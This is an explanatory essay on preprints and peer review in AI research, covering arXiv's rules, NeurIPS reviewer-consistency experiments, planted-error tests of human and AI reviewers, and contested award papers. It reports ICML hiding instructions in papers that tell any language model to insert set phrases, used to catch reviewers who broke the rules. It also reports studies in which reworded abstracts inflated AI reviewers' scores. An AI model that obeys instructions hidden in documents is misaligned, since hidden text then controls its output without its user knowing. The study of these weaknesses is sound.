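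This is a loose measure. A paper with one arXiv reference among sixty counts as much as a paper that relies on arXiv throughout, and the cited work may have passed review since. The search may also have picked up technical papers, because in reinforcement learning a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. The study is better evidence that policy scholars now treat arXiv as a normal source than of how much they depend on unreviewed work.

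### Why researchers post before review

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction, who rarely described preprints as a substitute for publication. Thirteen mentioned visibility. One doctoral student recommended posting before a big conference, which releases thousands of papers at once, because readers are tired by the time it ends. Others wanted citations early, since authors who need a reference will cite whatever is available. One compared arXiv to insurance against losing that recognition.

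Fear of being overtaken was also common. One interviewee recalled two very similar papers that appeared on arXiv two days apart. If either group had waited for a conference, it would have looked like the imitator. Posting on arXiv establishes who was first, and it helps students who are looking for jobs while their papers are under review. These motives come from competition, which would continue without arXiv.

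Dissatisfaction with review itself was nearly as widespread. Seven interviewees complained that it was slow, and eleven that it was poor or too strict. One had a paper rejected after two years of review and minor revisions. She also said that authors must satisfy even unreasonable reviewers to get accepted, and that some then prefer the earlier version on arXiv. An assistant professor said she would post work she found interesting even though reviewers might reject it. Authors can use arXiv to share such a paper even after reviewers reject it, whether the paper is good or bad.

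Ten of the same interviewees worried about the lack of quality control in preprints, and the professor who complained about Google Scholar thought there was "a lot of garbage on arXiv". Five said that preprints earn too little formal recognition in matters such as tenure and grants. This helps explain why conferences keep growing, since academics still need accepted papers. Most interviewees thought that neither preprints nor published papers were of higher quality by default.

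Fifteen interviews can show which reasons exist, but not how common they are. The researchers recruited mostly by direct email, and seven of the participants were doctoral students. Almost all worked at universities, so the study provides little evidence about company researchers, whose careers may depend less on publications.

Publication delays matter more in AI than in most fields because the models being studied keep changing. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) calculated the age of the newest AI model in each of 40 studies that appeared in the year to July 2026. The median was 395 days in the 25 journal articles and 56 days in the 14 preprints. Only three of the 40 studies had clearly rerun any of their tests on a newer model.

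Iacono chose the studies for variety, not at random, and coded them without a second checker, so the medians don't describe the whole field. Journal review also can't explain the whole gap, since three preprints posted on one day in July 2026 had tested models between 455 and 722 days old. Still, a reader who waits for the journal version of a claim about what AI systems can do may get a carefully checked answer about a model that few people still use. Corrections lose value in the same way, because the disputed model may have had several successors by the time a journal prints a rebuttal.

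### Company reports and forum posts

Company technical reports are the most influential work that often goes unreviewed. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 report has 11,000 citations, several times as many as ADADELTA had in 2019. Some company research passes review later, as DeepSeek's R1 report did at *Nature*, but a company can sell a model without a conference's approval. One of the academics in Zhou and colleagues' study thought industrial labs invest too much in their research to risk losing its novelty through a rejection. Suh and colleagues add that companies use preprints to attract staff and influence public discussion, and that early release brings outside feedback.

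Almost all the counts above omit forum posts. Crossref and DBLP index formal publications, and a search of arXiv won't find an argument that exists only on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. The figures therefore understate how much unreviewed work AI safety researchers rely on, though the size of the gap can't be estimated from them.

Alignment researchers disagree about whether this work should become formal papers. Those in favour argue that a post may never reach the person best able to refute it, because academics elsewhere seldom search forums for evidence. Writing a paper also makes authors address earlier research and define their claims precisely enough for a stranger to test. A paper is easier to cite too, so critics outside the forum have more reason to engage with it.

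Those who prefer posts reply that writing a paper takes weeks and review takes months, which is hard to justify when the idea is half-formed and the author mainly wants to know whether it is worth pursuing. They also doubt that conference reviewers would understand the work. An interviewee in another new area, AI and law, told Zhou and colleagues that reviewers in each discipline tended to send him to the other. He also had trouble placing short policy briefs at conferences, and turned to arXiv and his own blog instead.

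Whether a forum post should also be published elsewhere depends largely on where its likely critics are. If the post reports an experiment on a widely used model, thousands of people outside the forum could check it, and publishing it only on the forum wastes their help. If it makes an early argument about how a future system might reason, the few people able to judge it may already read the forum. Putting the post on arXiv as well used to be a reasonable compromise, but this has become harder for arguments without new results because arXiv may now treat them as position papers.

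### arXiv as a gatekeeper

arXiv now posts survey articles and position papers in computer science only after peer review, a rule it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025). The computer science section was receiving hundreds of surveys a month, according to the arXiv statement that 404 Media quoted, and many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". Language models had made such articles quick to produce. arXiv described the rule as stricter enforcement of existing policy and said that its other sections might follow if they had the same problem.

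Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, explained to Singh (2025) why its light screening had stopped working. A moderator who knew a field could once tell from a glance at an abstract whether the author understood the subject. Ginsparg called this "career review", as distinct from peer review. Language models now produce fluent abstracts and long reference lists for papers with huge gaps in the argument, and a moderator has to read closely to find those gaps. Rejections had risen since 2023, and most of the extra submissions came from people new to arXiv.

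When moderators read submissions more closely, they come nearer to doing the peer review that preprints were supposed to postpone. Ulrike Hahn complained about this after arXiv rejected a submission for lacking "sufficient original or substantive scholarly research". Hahn (2026) points out in *Is AI killing scientific reform?* that other researchers are meant to make that judgment, and that preprints exist so they can do so openly and quickly. Hahn objects to gatekeeping, a venue's power to decide what counts as published research, which includes the power to shut out sound work. When a moderator rejects a paper this way, the author gets no review to answer and readers never see the paper.

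arXiv has also begun to use peer review as a test of trust. It suspends authors for a year if they submit papers with clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. Some can return only with work that a reputable journal or conference has accepted, and typically regain normal access after three such papers, its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026). SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, went further for a while. Cohen (2026), its director, reported that it turned away papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators.

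The rule on surveys and position papers could make it harder to correct errors. Researchers can use surveys to show that published results contradict one another, and position papers to argue that a popular test measures the wrong thing. To post either kind of paper in arXiv's computer science section, they must first persuade reviewers, some of whom may use the methods being criticized. Critics with new experimental results can still submit an ordinary research paper.

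*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) offers a mathematical version of this worry. Suppose that a share *s* of papers repeat an AI system's answer to some question, and that each of the others, written with more care, has a probability *q* of being right. Suppose also that reviewers accept every paper that agrees with the AI but accept dissenting papers only with probability *r*. When the AI is wrong, a summary that follows the majority of accepted papers will still be right if

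*s* < 1 − 1 / (*q*(1 + *r*))

If careful papers are right 80% of the time and a preprint server accepts every dissenting paper, the summary is right as long as fewer than 37.5% of papers repeat the AI. If reviewers accept only half of the dissenting papers, the limit falls to about 17%. The paper concludes that arXiv's rule subjects preprints to a filter they would otherwise avoid. This result depends on reviewers being biased against dissent. A filter that treated both sides alike would leave the limit at 37.5%. The result also applies less directly to surveys and position papers than to the research articles that arXiv still accepts without review.

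arXiv's defenders can point to the workload. The 40,363 submissions it received in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris, and volunteers do the moderating. Avasthi objects that the limit of two submissions a month makes the supply of science depend on how much time those volunteers have. So far it has not reduced the total. arXiv received about 42,000 new papers in October, the first month of the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

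## Experiments on peer review at AI conferences

How much a field loses when authors skip review depends on what share of flawed papers reviewers would have caught. AI conferences have run several experiments on their own reviewers. The best known measured how often reviewers agree, and only a few small ones tested whether reviewers notice errors.

### Two committees, one set of papers

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2014 and sent about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. They divided the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees had the expertise they needed. Authors replied to each set of reviews separately, and the conference took any paper that either committee accepted.

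*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that both committees reviewed the same 166 papers and disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 were on both lists. A paper accepted by one committee therefore had about an even chance of being accepted by the other.

The NeurIPS chairs repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 23.0% of the papers. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed about 35.1%. Again, about half (50.6%) of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The committees agreed even less about which papers deserved a talk or a "spotlight".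 One committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common.

Annual submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, and its decisions did not become less consistent. Such repeated measurements are rare, and this one is evidence that growth had not made AI reviewing more arbitrary by 2021. But the 2014 sample was small, so the comparison could have missed a moderate change. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would have accepted between 38% and just over 60% of the papers the first accepted. Conferences have also kept growing. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to ICML, another of the largest conferences, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026.

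### Agreement and error-finding

Two committees can agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept papers based on the number of references. The committees would agree perfectly, but their decisions would have nothing to do with merit. Similarly, two committees that both overlook a bug will agree to accept the paper.

Committees can also disagree when neither has missed an error, because reviewers judge novelty and importance as well as soundness. Cortes and Lawrence separated these influences with a statistical model. The score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* is

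*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *f*ᵢ is the part of the score that all the paper's reviewers share, *b*ⱼ is the reviewer's general leniency or strictness, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27. So, apart from differences in leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. When Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference with three such reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted about 63% of the first one's choices. That is higher than the 50% they observed, but within the margin of error. Differences of opinion could therefore explain most of the inconsistency.

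Area chairs gave a similar account in 2021. The organisers showed them the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers with split decisions. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline. The chair stood by the original decision in 45% and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues report that in some of the splits, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers over what it considered fatal flaws, although one committee had accepted each of them. The committees disagreed about whether flaws in two more papers were fatal, and the conference eventually accepted both on conditions.

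At least one committee accepted 302 of the 882 papers, so the four with fatal flaws make up just over 1% of accepted papers. The true share could be much higher, because nobody counted the flaws that both committees missed. The organisers could have estimated that number if they had recorded every serious flaw each committee found. If each committee had found 40 flaws, with 10 in common, each would have found a quarter of the flaws the other found. This suggests that each found about a quarter of all the flaws, which would put the total at about 160, with 90 missed by both. The estimate would be too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to see.

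### Scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked whether reviewers' scores had predicted citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, they found no significant relationship (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). Reviewers' answers to a separate question, about whether a paper might have a major impact, predicted citations slightly better, at 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own assessments, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers both make reviewers more confident and attract more citations.

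Reviewers' scores predicted citations somewhat better among rejected papers than among accepted ones, with a correlation of 0.22. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones. Selection may explain part of the difference in correlation, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrower range of scores weakens the correlation. Reviewers also badly misjudged some rejected papers, one of which ended up with more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

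Citations are a poor measure of errors, so the search for rejected papers is more relevant to the detection rate. Cortes and Lawrence found 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected. Other venues had published 427 of them, 177 were only on arXiv, and 76 were online without an identifiable venue. More than half of the rejected papers still reached readers in some form. Some authors will have used the reviews to fix mistakes first, but the study didn't compare versions, so the number of flaws that survived is unknown.

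### Planted errors and human reviewers

Researchers can directly measure how well reviewers detect errors by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers report. Medical journals tried this long before AI conferences did, in trials led by Fiona Godlee, Sara Schroter and others. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses in a manuscript, and training them helped little.

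A paper's reviewers can together catch more errors than each does alone. Three independent reviewers who each notice 30% of errors would together notice 66%, but the real figure is probably lower because reviewers with similar training tend to overlook the same things. Counting errors can also make review look worse than it is, because a reviewer who finds one fatal mistake may recommend rejection without looking for others.

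Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, ran a planted-error experiment at a leading AI conference. Slides on the NeurIPS website describe the design. Shah's team wrote three versions of a paper, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. The errors were in the main text, which reviewers are supposed to read, and the papers went through the conference's normal review with the programme chairs' cooperation. Kim and colleagues report that only one of the 79 human reviews identified the flaw.

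In *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, a student newspaper's report of a talk by Shah, Makkuni (2025) writes that 54 reviewers did not comment on the section with the error, 19 thought it was sound, and one wrote that it "looks really fishy". That adds up to 74, leaving five reviews unaccounted for. The 19 approvals are more worrying than the 54 reviews that didn't mention the section. A reviewer who disliked the paper for other reasons might not have bothered to mention it, but a reviewer who called it sound had considered it and missed the error.

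If each reviewer has a 1 in 79 chance of noticing an error, at least one of four independent reviewers will notice it about 5% of the time. That is far below the 30% detection rate assumed in the model of uncorrected flaws. However, the experiment tested only three errors in versions of one paper, and Shah's slides list generalisability as an important limitation. Reviewers may do much better with other kinds of error. Still, the result shows that a serious mistake in a paper's main contribution can get past dozens of reviewers at a top conference.

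Area chairs may also struggle to tell which reviewers have checked a paper properly. Kim and colleagues cite Shah's finding that reviewers' stated confidence and expertise did not correlate with the quality of their reviews. Shah judged quality by objective criteria, such as whether a review made false or unsupported claims.

Selective conferences also stop flawed papers by accident. NeurIPS rejected about three-quarters of its submissions in 2021, so it would probably have rejected a paper with an unnoticed error, along with a similar paper without the error. That hardly counts as detection, because the authors learn nothing about the flaw and can submit the same paper elsewhere. In the 2021 experiment, when one committee rejected a paper, the other had a 15% chance of accepting it.

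### When a preprint reveals the authors

Preprints can also affect review itself, because a reviewer can often find out who wrote an anonymous submission by searching for its title.

At a 2017 conference on web search and data mining, Andrew Tomkins and colleagues tested whether seeing authors' names affects reviewers' recommendations. They assigned each paper to some reviewers who could see the names and others who couldn't. Those who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and papers from leading universities and companies. Because both groups reviewed the same papers, differences in paper quality can't explain this result.

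Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at ICML and at EC, a conference on economics and computation, in 2021. More than a third said they had searched online for a paper they were reviewing. Preprints from higher-ranked institutions were only slightly more visible outside the review process than other preprints, with correlations of 0.06 at ICML and 0.05 at EC.

Those two studies suggest that posting a preprint early could help well-known authors get papers accepted. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022. Authors chose whether to post early, and they may be more inclined to post their better papers, which would make early posting look useful even if it did nothing. To correct for this, the researchers used later citations as a stand-in for quality. Roughly, if papers posted early also collect more citations, they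 attribute the extra citations to the papers' quality and adjust the apparent effect on acceptance to match.

They concluded that early posting may slightly raise a paper's chance of acceptance. The effect didn't differ significantly between authors with many and few citations, or between higher- and lower-ranked institutions. The correction is valid only if early posting doesn't itself bring citations, but some of the academics Zhou and colleagues interviewed posted early to gain them. If early posting does bring citations, the correction removes too much, and the true effect on acceptance is larger.

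None of the three studies counted errors. If reviewers check a famous group's work less carefully, preprints would cause them to miss a larger share of the errors in the papers most likely to be widely cited. Testing this would require planting errors in papers under both famous and unknown names.

### Planted errors and AI reviewers

Researchers have run similar tests on language models since 2023. For *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error, and gave them to GPT-4. In Shah's conference experiment, according to Makkuni, GPT-4 caught the most obvious error every time but found a less obvious one only when the prompt directed it to the right part of the paper.

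Later tests used full papers and many more errors. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built an AI reviewer for the AAAI conference. It examines a paper in five stages, running code to check calculations and searching the web for related work, and then criticises and revises its own draft review. To test it, they had a language model insert errors into papers from the previous year's conference. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used 15 machine learning preprints posted on a single day in July 2026, with errors ranging from subtle to blatant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) altered ten psychology papers, sometimes by deleting important information.

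| Test | AI reviewer | Errors planted | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Shah | GPT-4 | 13 | 54% |
| Biswas and colleagues | Language model with one simple prompt | 783 | 43% |
| Biswas and colleagues | AAAI's multi-stage system | 783 | 64% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Two small open models tuned for reviewing | 180 | 2% and 3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Best system (GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions) | 180 | 81% |
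| Litvak | Best single system (GPT-5.5) | 100 | 71% |
| Litvak | All systems combined | 100 | 93% |

One of the two small models was trained on about 79,000 real reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. Its failure fits Shah's result, since a model that imitates conference reviewers will rarely point out errors if the reviewers rarely do. But the model is also much smaller than the leading ones, which could explain the failure equally well.

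Nobody gave human reviewers the same errors, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the one review in 79. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the best AI reviewers now notice many errors that conference reviewers miss. It is less certain how far this applies to errors that authors make themselves. Language models helped create the errors in all three later tests and also judged whether each review had found them. Authors' own mistakes may be harder to spot than those a model has inserted into a finished paper.

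The tests also left out errors that don't show in the text, such as bugs in scoring code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that automated checkers caught nearly all planted failures in running code when they had the logs, but were worse at detecting mismatches between a paper and its code. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system pointed out that it was missing. An AI paper that omits its unsuccessful training runs has a similar gap.

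Authors can run tools like these on a preprint before posting it, and readers can run them before relying on a result, without waiting for a conference. The AAAI system cost less than a dollar per paper, and the best system in Litvak's test cost about 30 cents. Deciding which criticisms are right takes more work. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on ten papers, but Litvak didn't check how many were valid. Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms on copies of the papers without planted errors and found rates below 10% for most systems.

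### AI reviews at a real conference

All 22,977 papers that reached full review at AAAI's 2026 conference received a clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Authors and committee members could rate reviews of both kinds on a scale from −2 to 2, and Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human reviews at identifying technical errors, but thought they were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

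Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have had trouble catching, and 49% agreed that it missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their evaluation of the paper. So even if the AI reviews found many real errors, they may have had little effect on which papers the conference accepted, though authors could still have used them to fix their papers. The respondents were volunteers giving their impressions, and nobody checked how many of the reported errors were real, so the survey can't show what share of errors the AI reviews caught.

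*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with unusually careful human ones. A Harvard service had paid experts to write detailed, constructive reviews of 124 draft papers, many of them in the social sciences. King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same drafts, in one condition with the same instructions and no outside tools. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared the reviews with their sources hidden, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews were rated higher on every criterion, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate.

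That last figure helps readers judge how far to trust a review, but it doesn't show how many of a paper's flaws the review found. A review could make ten correct criticisms and miss the mistake that invalidates the main result. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether authors improved their papers in response. King and Worthington cite earlier comparisons that were less one-sided. In one, of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, of 40 cardiology manuscripts, editors mostly preferred the AI reviews.

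### Rules on language models at ICML

Conferences must also decide whether and how human reviewers may use language models. ICML compared two rules in 2026. The conservative rule banned language models. The permissive rule let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule, Kim and colleagues randomly moved 1,686 to the conservative one.

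The rule made almost no difference to the outcome. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the conservative rule and 26.5% of the others, and average scores differed by 0.01 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. The higher ratings may partly reflect the extra length, since an earlier NeurIPS experiment found that people gave higher ratings to reviews padded with useless text.

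Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted at least one forbidden use. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers under the ban, telling any language model to include two phrases in its output. This exposed 398 reviewers who had submitted papers of their own, and ICML rejected 497 of those papers.

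This widespread rule-breaking limits what the trial can show. Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned some willing reviewers to one rule or the other and compared their reviews of the same papers. Software for detecting AI text classified 48% of the reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive rule, a difference of only 13 percentage points. If using a language model made a reviewer score papers half a point higher, the average scores under the two rules would differ by only about 0.06, within the trial's margin of error. The trial is good evidence that changing the rule changed little at ICML, but weaker evidence that language models don't affect reviewers' judgment. Nobody counted the errors reviewers found, so the trial doesn't show whether either rule helped them find more.

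### Rewording a paper to please an AI reviewer

Authors who expect an AI reviewer can tailor their papers to it. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (June 2026) tested whether rewording only the abstract would raise the score an AI reviewer gave the whole paper. It often did, most easily for papers the AI reviewer had rejected. One rewording strategy worked on more than half of the papers the AI reviewer had firmly rejected and raised their average rating by at least 1.25 points.

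Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes a study of more than 500 arXiv preprints in which changing only the presentation, not the methods or results, raised AI reviewers' scores. It also describes another study in which confident claims of novelty generally raised scores and cautious ones lowered them, though the effect varied between models.

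A conference that used AI reviewers' scores to decide which papers to accept would therefore reward authors for overstating their results. These experiments measured scores, so they don't show whether rewording also makes an AI reviewer miss errors. A list of specific errors is harder to manipulate than a score, because an area chair can check each one against the paper.

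## Audits of what peer review lets through and turns away

Conferences do accept bad papers and reject good ones, but it is hard to tell how often, because much of the evidence consists of cases that somebody happened to notice. People who want to publish before review often cite these errors to argue that skipping review does little harm.

*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) collects accepted papers that other researchers later contested. Two of them had won Outstanding Paper awards at ICML.

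### A privacy claim based on an unfair comparison

Dataset condensation replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one that trains a model almost as well. *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022), which won one of the 2022 awards, argued that condensation also protects the privacy of the people whose data are in the original set.

They tested this with a membership inference attack, in which an attacker studies a trained model and guesses whether each example belonged to the original dataset. Half of the examples did, so an attacker who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time. The attacker's score is

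attack advantage = 2 × (success rate − 50%)

In Dong and colleagues' results, condensation looked far safer than the much simpler method of shrinking a dataset by keeping a random 1% of it. They reported an advantage of about 1% against condensation and 92.8% against the random subset.

*No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* (Carlini, Feldman and Nasr, 2022) found that the two figures came from different tests. The attacker had to guess about every image in the condensation test, but in the random-subset test it only had to separate the images the model had trained on from an equal number it had never seen, which is much easier. When Carlini and colleagues used the condensation test on the random subset, the attacker's advantage fell to 1.6%, not significantly different from the result for condensation.

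The attacker's advantage could hardly have been higher. Suppose a model trains on 500 of 50,000 images and the attacker recognises all 500. The attacker still learns nothing about the other 49,500, and if they guess that none of those belonged to the original dataset, they will be right about 51% of the time overall. Carlini and colleagues give the resulting advantage, 2%, as the ceiling.

The proof had a different problem. It aimed to establish differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. An algorithm *A* is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example, and any set of outcomes *O*,

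P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *O*) ≤ exp(*ε*) × P(*A*(*D*′) ∈ *O*)

Dong and colleagues assumed that training picks a model with probability proportional to exp(−total loss), where the loss measures the model's errors on the training data. Researchers already knew that any algorithm that picks models this way is differentially private, with *ε* equal to twice the range of the loss, so Dong and colleagues had assumed roughly what they were trying to prove.

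The proof also covered only a simplified kind of condensation, which turns each starting example *s*′ᵢ into

*s*ᵢ = *s*′ᵢ − (average of the starting examples) + (average of the full dataset)

If the starting examples are a random sample of the dataset, the two averages nearly cancel and condensation changes almost nothing.

The privacy also came with a loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a model trained on the condensed data reached 59% accuracy, while the best models trained on the full data exceeded 96%. Earlier methods with a mathematical privacy guarantee had reached 64% and 66%. Carlini and colleagues also built a worst case with two datasets that differed by a single image, and could tell every time which one a model had come from.

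A reviewer could have caught the unfair comparison without reading any code. Dong and colleagues wrote in the paper that "we vary a little bit the attack setting", and they reported that a version of condensation did about as well as the random subset when both faced the easier test. Carlini and Nasr, who did catch the problem, were unusually well placed to do so because they had helped design the attack that Dong and colleagues used. They posted their note about two months after the conference. In January 2026, the official page for the award-winning paper still had the original abstract, with no correction and no link to the note.

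### A dispute about what was new

The second case concerns credit more than correctness. Defazio and Mishchenko (2023), in *Learning-Rate-Free Learning by D-Adaptation*, tackled an old nuisance in gradient descent, the procedure that trains most AI models by repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that reduces their error. Someone has to choose the learning rate *γ*, which controls the size of each adjustment. For a convex function (one shaped like a bowl) whose slope never exceeds *G*, *n* steps of gradient descent give an averaged solution with an error of at most

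*D*² / (2*γn*) + *γG*² / 2

Here *D* is the distance from the starting point to the best solution. The bound is smallest when *γ* = *D* / (*G*√*n*), where the bound equals *DG* / √*n*. But nobody knows *D* in advance. Guessing it ten times too high or too low makes the bound about five times larger.

D-Adaptation estimates *D* as it runs. Defazio and Mishchenko proved that, given enough steps, it converges at the best possible rate, and they called it the first method of its type to do so without an extra logarithmic factor in the bound. It also matched hand-tuned learning rates on more than a dozen practical problems.

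Francesco Orabona, who works on methods of this type, replied in August 2023 with a blog post titled *Yet another ICML award fiasco*. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Orabona claimed that the paper's core contribution was eight years old and that similar algorithms already had stronger guarantees. Orabona also objected that the paper's guarantee holds only when the slope is known exactly. Ordinary training estimates the slope from random batches of data. AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2023 outstanding paper award winners* (2023) nevertheless describes the paper as a contribution to "stochastic convex optimization", the version with random batches.

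Nobody independent has ruled on the dispute, and Orabona is a co-author of Schaeffer and colleagues' paper. Even if Orabona is right, people who use D-Adaptation lose nothing, because the complaint is about the method's novelty, not whether it works. Reviewers are likely to miss this kind of problem because checking the proof won't reveal it, and only someone who knows the older papers will recognise the result. In April 2026 ICML still listed Defazio and Mishchenko's paper among its award winners. They last revised their arXiv version in July 2023, a month before Orabona's post.

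AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2022 outstanding paper award winners* (2022) lists ten awards, and there were six in 2023. Two of these 16 winners drew serious public challenges. Schaeffer and colleagues went looking for contested papers and could have found other years with none, so this doesn't establish an error rate of one in eight. Awards also attract expert readers, so a similar flaw in an ordinary paper might go unnoticed.

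### Corrections that hardly anyone sees

In both cases, the alleged flaw was in a peer-reviewed paper, and the criticism appeared without review. Anyone who looks for criticism of these two papers can find it, but other corrections are much harder to find.

Sophia is an optimiser, an algorithm for updating a model during training, and its designers reported that it beat the widely used Adam family. In 2024 Keller Jordan pointed out on Twitter that they had badly tuned the Adam-family optimiser they compared it with. A new method with a good learning rate will usually beat an old one with a poor learning rate, even if it is no better. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Jordan never documented the problem anywhere but Twitter, and said that other researchers wouldn't value a paper about it. Readers of the Sophia paper have no obvious way to learn of his objection.

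Other papers can also build on a mistake for years. In "best-of-*n*" sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and a second model picks the one it scores highest. A 2020 paper from OpenAI, published at NeurIPS, gave a formula for how far this moves the output from the model's normal behaviour, measured by a quantity called KL divergence:

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1) / *n*

Other researchers used the formula to study what happens when a system is pushed too hard towards a high score. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. If a model always writes the same answer to a question, picking the best of 16 changes nothing and the true divergence is zero, while the formula gives about 1.8. Two papers pointed out the error in 2024. Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has checked whether the earlier results change. They may not change much, since the upper limit can be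 close to the true value when a model's answers vary a lot.

The paper behind Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has almost 14,000 citations. Its second author has said publicly that the other author's results couldn't be reproduced. Readers can learn this only by piecing together comments from several websites.

### Why conferences rarely correct papers

A journal has permanent editors, who can print a correction, publish a critic's comment or retract a paper. This can be slow, as Gavin Schmidt found with the climate rebuttal, but somebody is responsible for it. Conference organisers mostly serve for one year, and the conference has usually ended by the time someone finds a flaw in a paper.

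Schaeffer and colleagues write that the largest machine learning conferences generally have no board that can remove an accepted paper and no way to attach a correction. Few authors withdraw a paper voluntarily, even after admitting a mistake. ICLR's public review pages come closest to letting critics comment beside a paper, but few readers of the finished paper look there. Schaeffer used those pages to allege that one 2025 submission left out evidence against its claim. By his account, the area chair rejected the paper, but more senior organisers overruled the decision and the conference gave the paper a spotlight.

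Formal publication may not bring a critique many more readers. Distill's critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) has about 2% as many citations as the paper. This comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, because researchers cite papers for many reasons but need to cite a critique only when they discuss the disputed point.

### The proposal for a refutations track

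Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to add a separate track for papers that refute or criticise earlier work. Reviewers would judge whether a submission is rigorous and constructive, and whether it challenges something central in an influential paper. They would reject complaints about minor details or missing credit, a rule that might exclude Orabona's criticism of D-Adaptation. The criticised researchers would take part in the review, and the conference would link the refutation to the original paper, as journals do with corrections.

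Critics can already submit to the main track, and some succeed. A 2021 paper re-examined more than 16 prominent papers in deep reinforcement learning, found that many of the claimed improvements weren't real, and won an award at NeurIPS. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that most critics have a harder time. They argue that reviewers who weren't interested in the original paper won't be interested in its refutation, and that reviewers with ties to its authors may be hostile. They point to the separate track that NeurIPS created for datasets in 2021 because it had decided that the main track gave researchers too little reason to build them.

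Rival groups could also use such a track to attack each other, and a refutation can itself be wrong. One group reported that a defence against adversarial examples didn't work, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues would rely on strict review and the original authors' replies to catch such cases. The planted-error experiments leave it unclear how much strict review can do, though reviewers of a refutation have an easier job because they know which table or assumption to check.

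The track would also miss most flawed papers. If it accepted only criticism of influential work, it would speed up correction of widely read papers but do little for the many that few people read, where errors probably last longest. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal. NeurIPS published their proposal in its 2025 position paper track.

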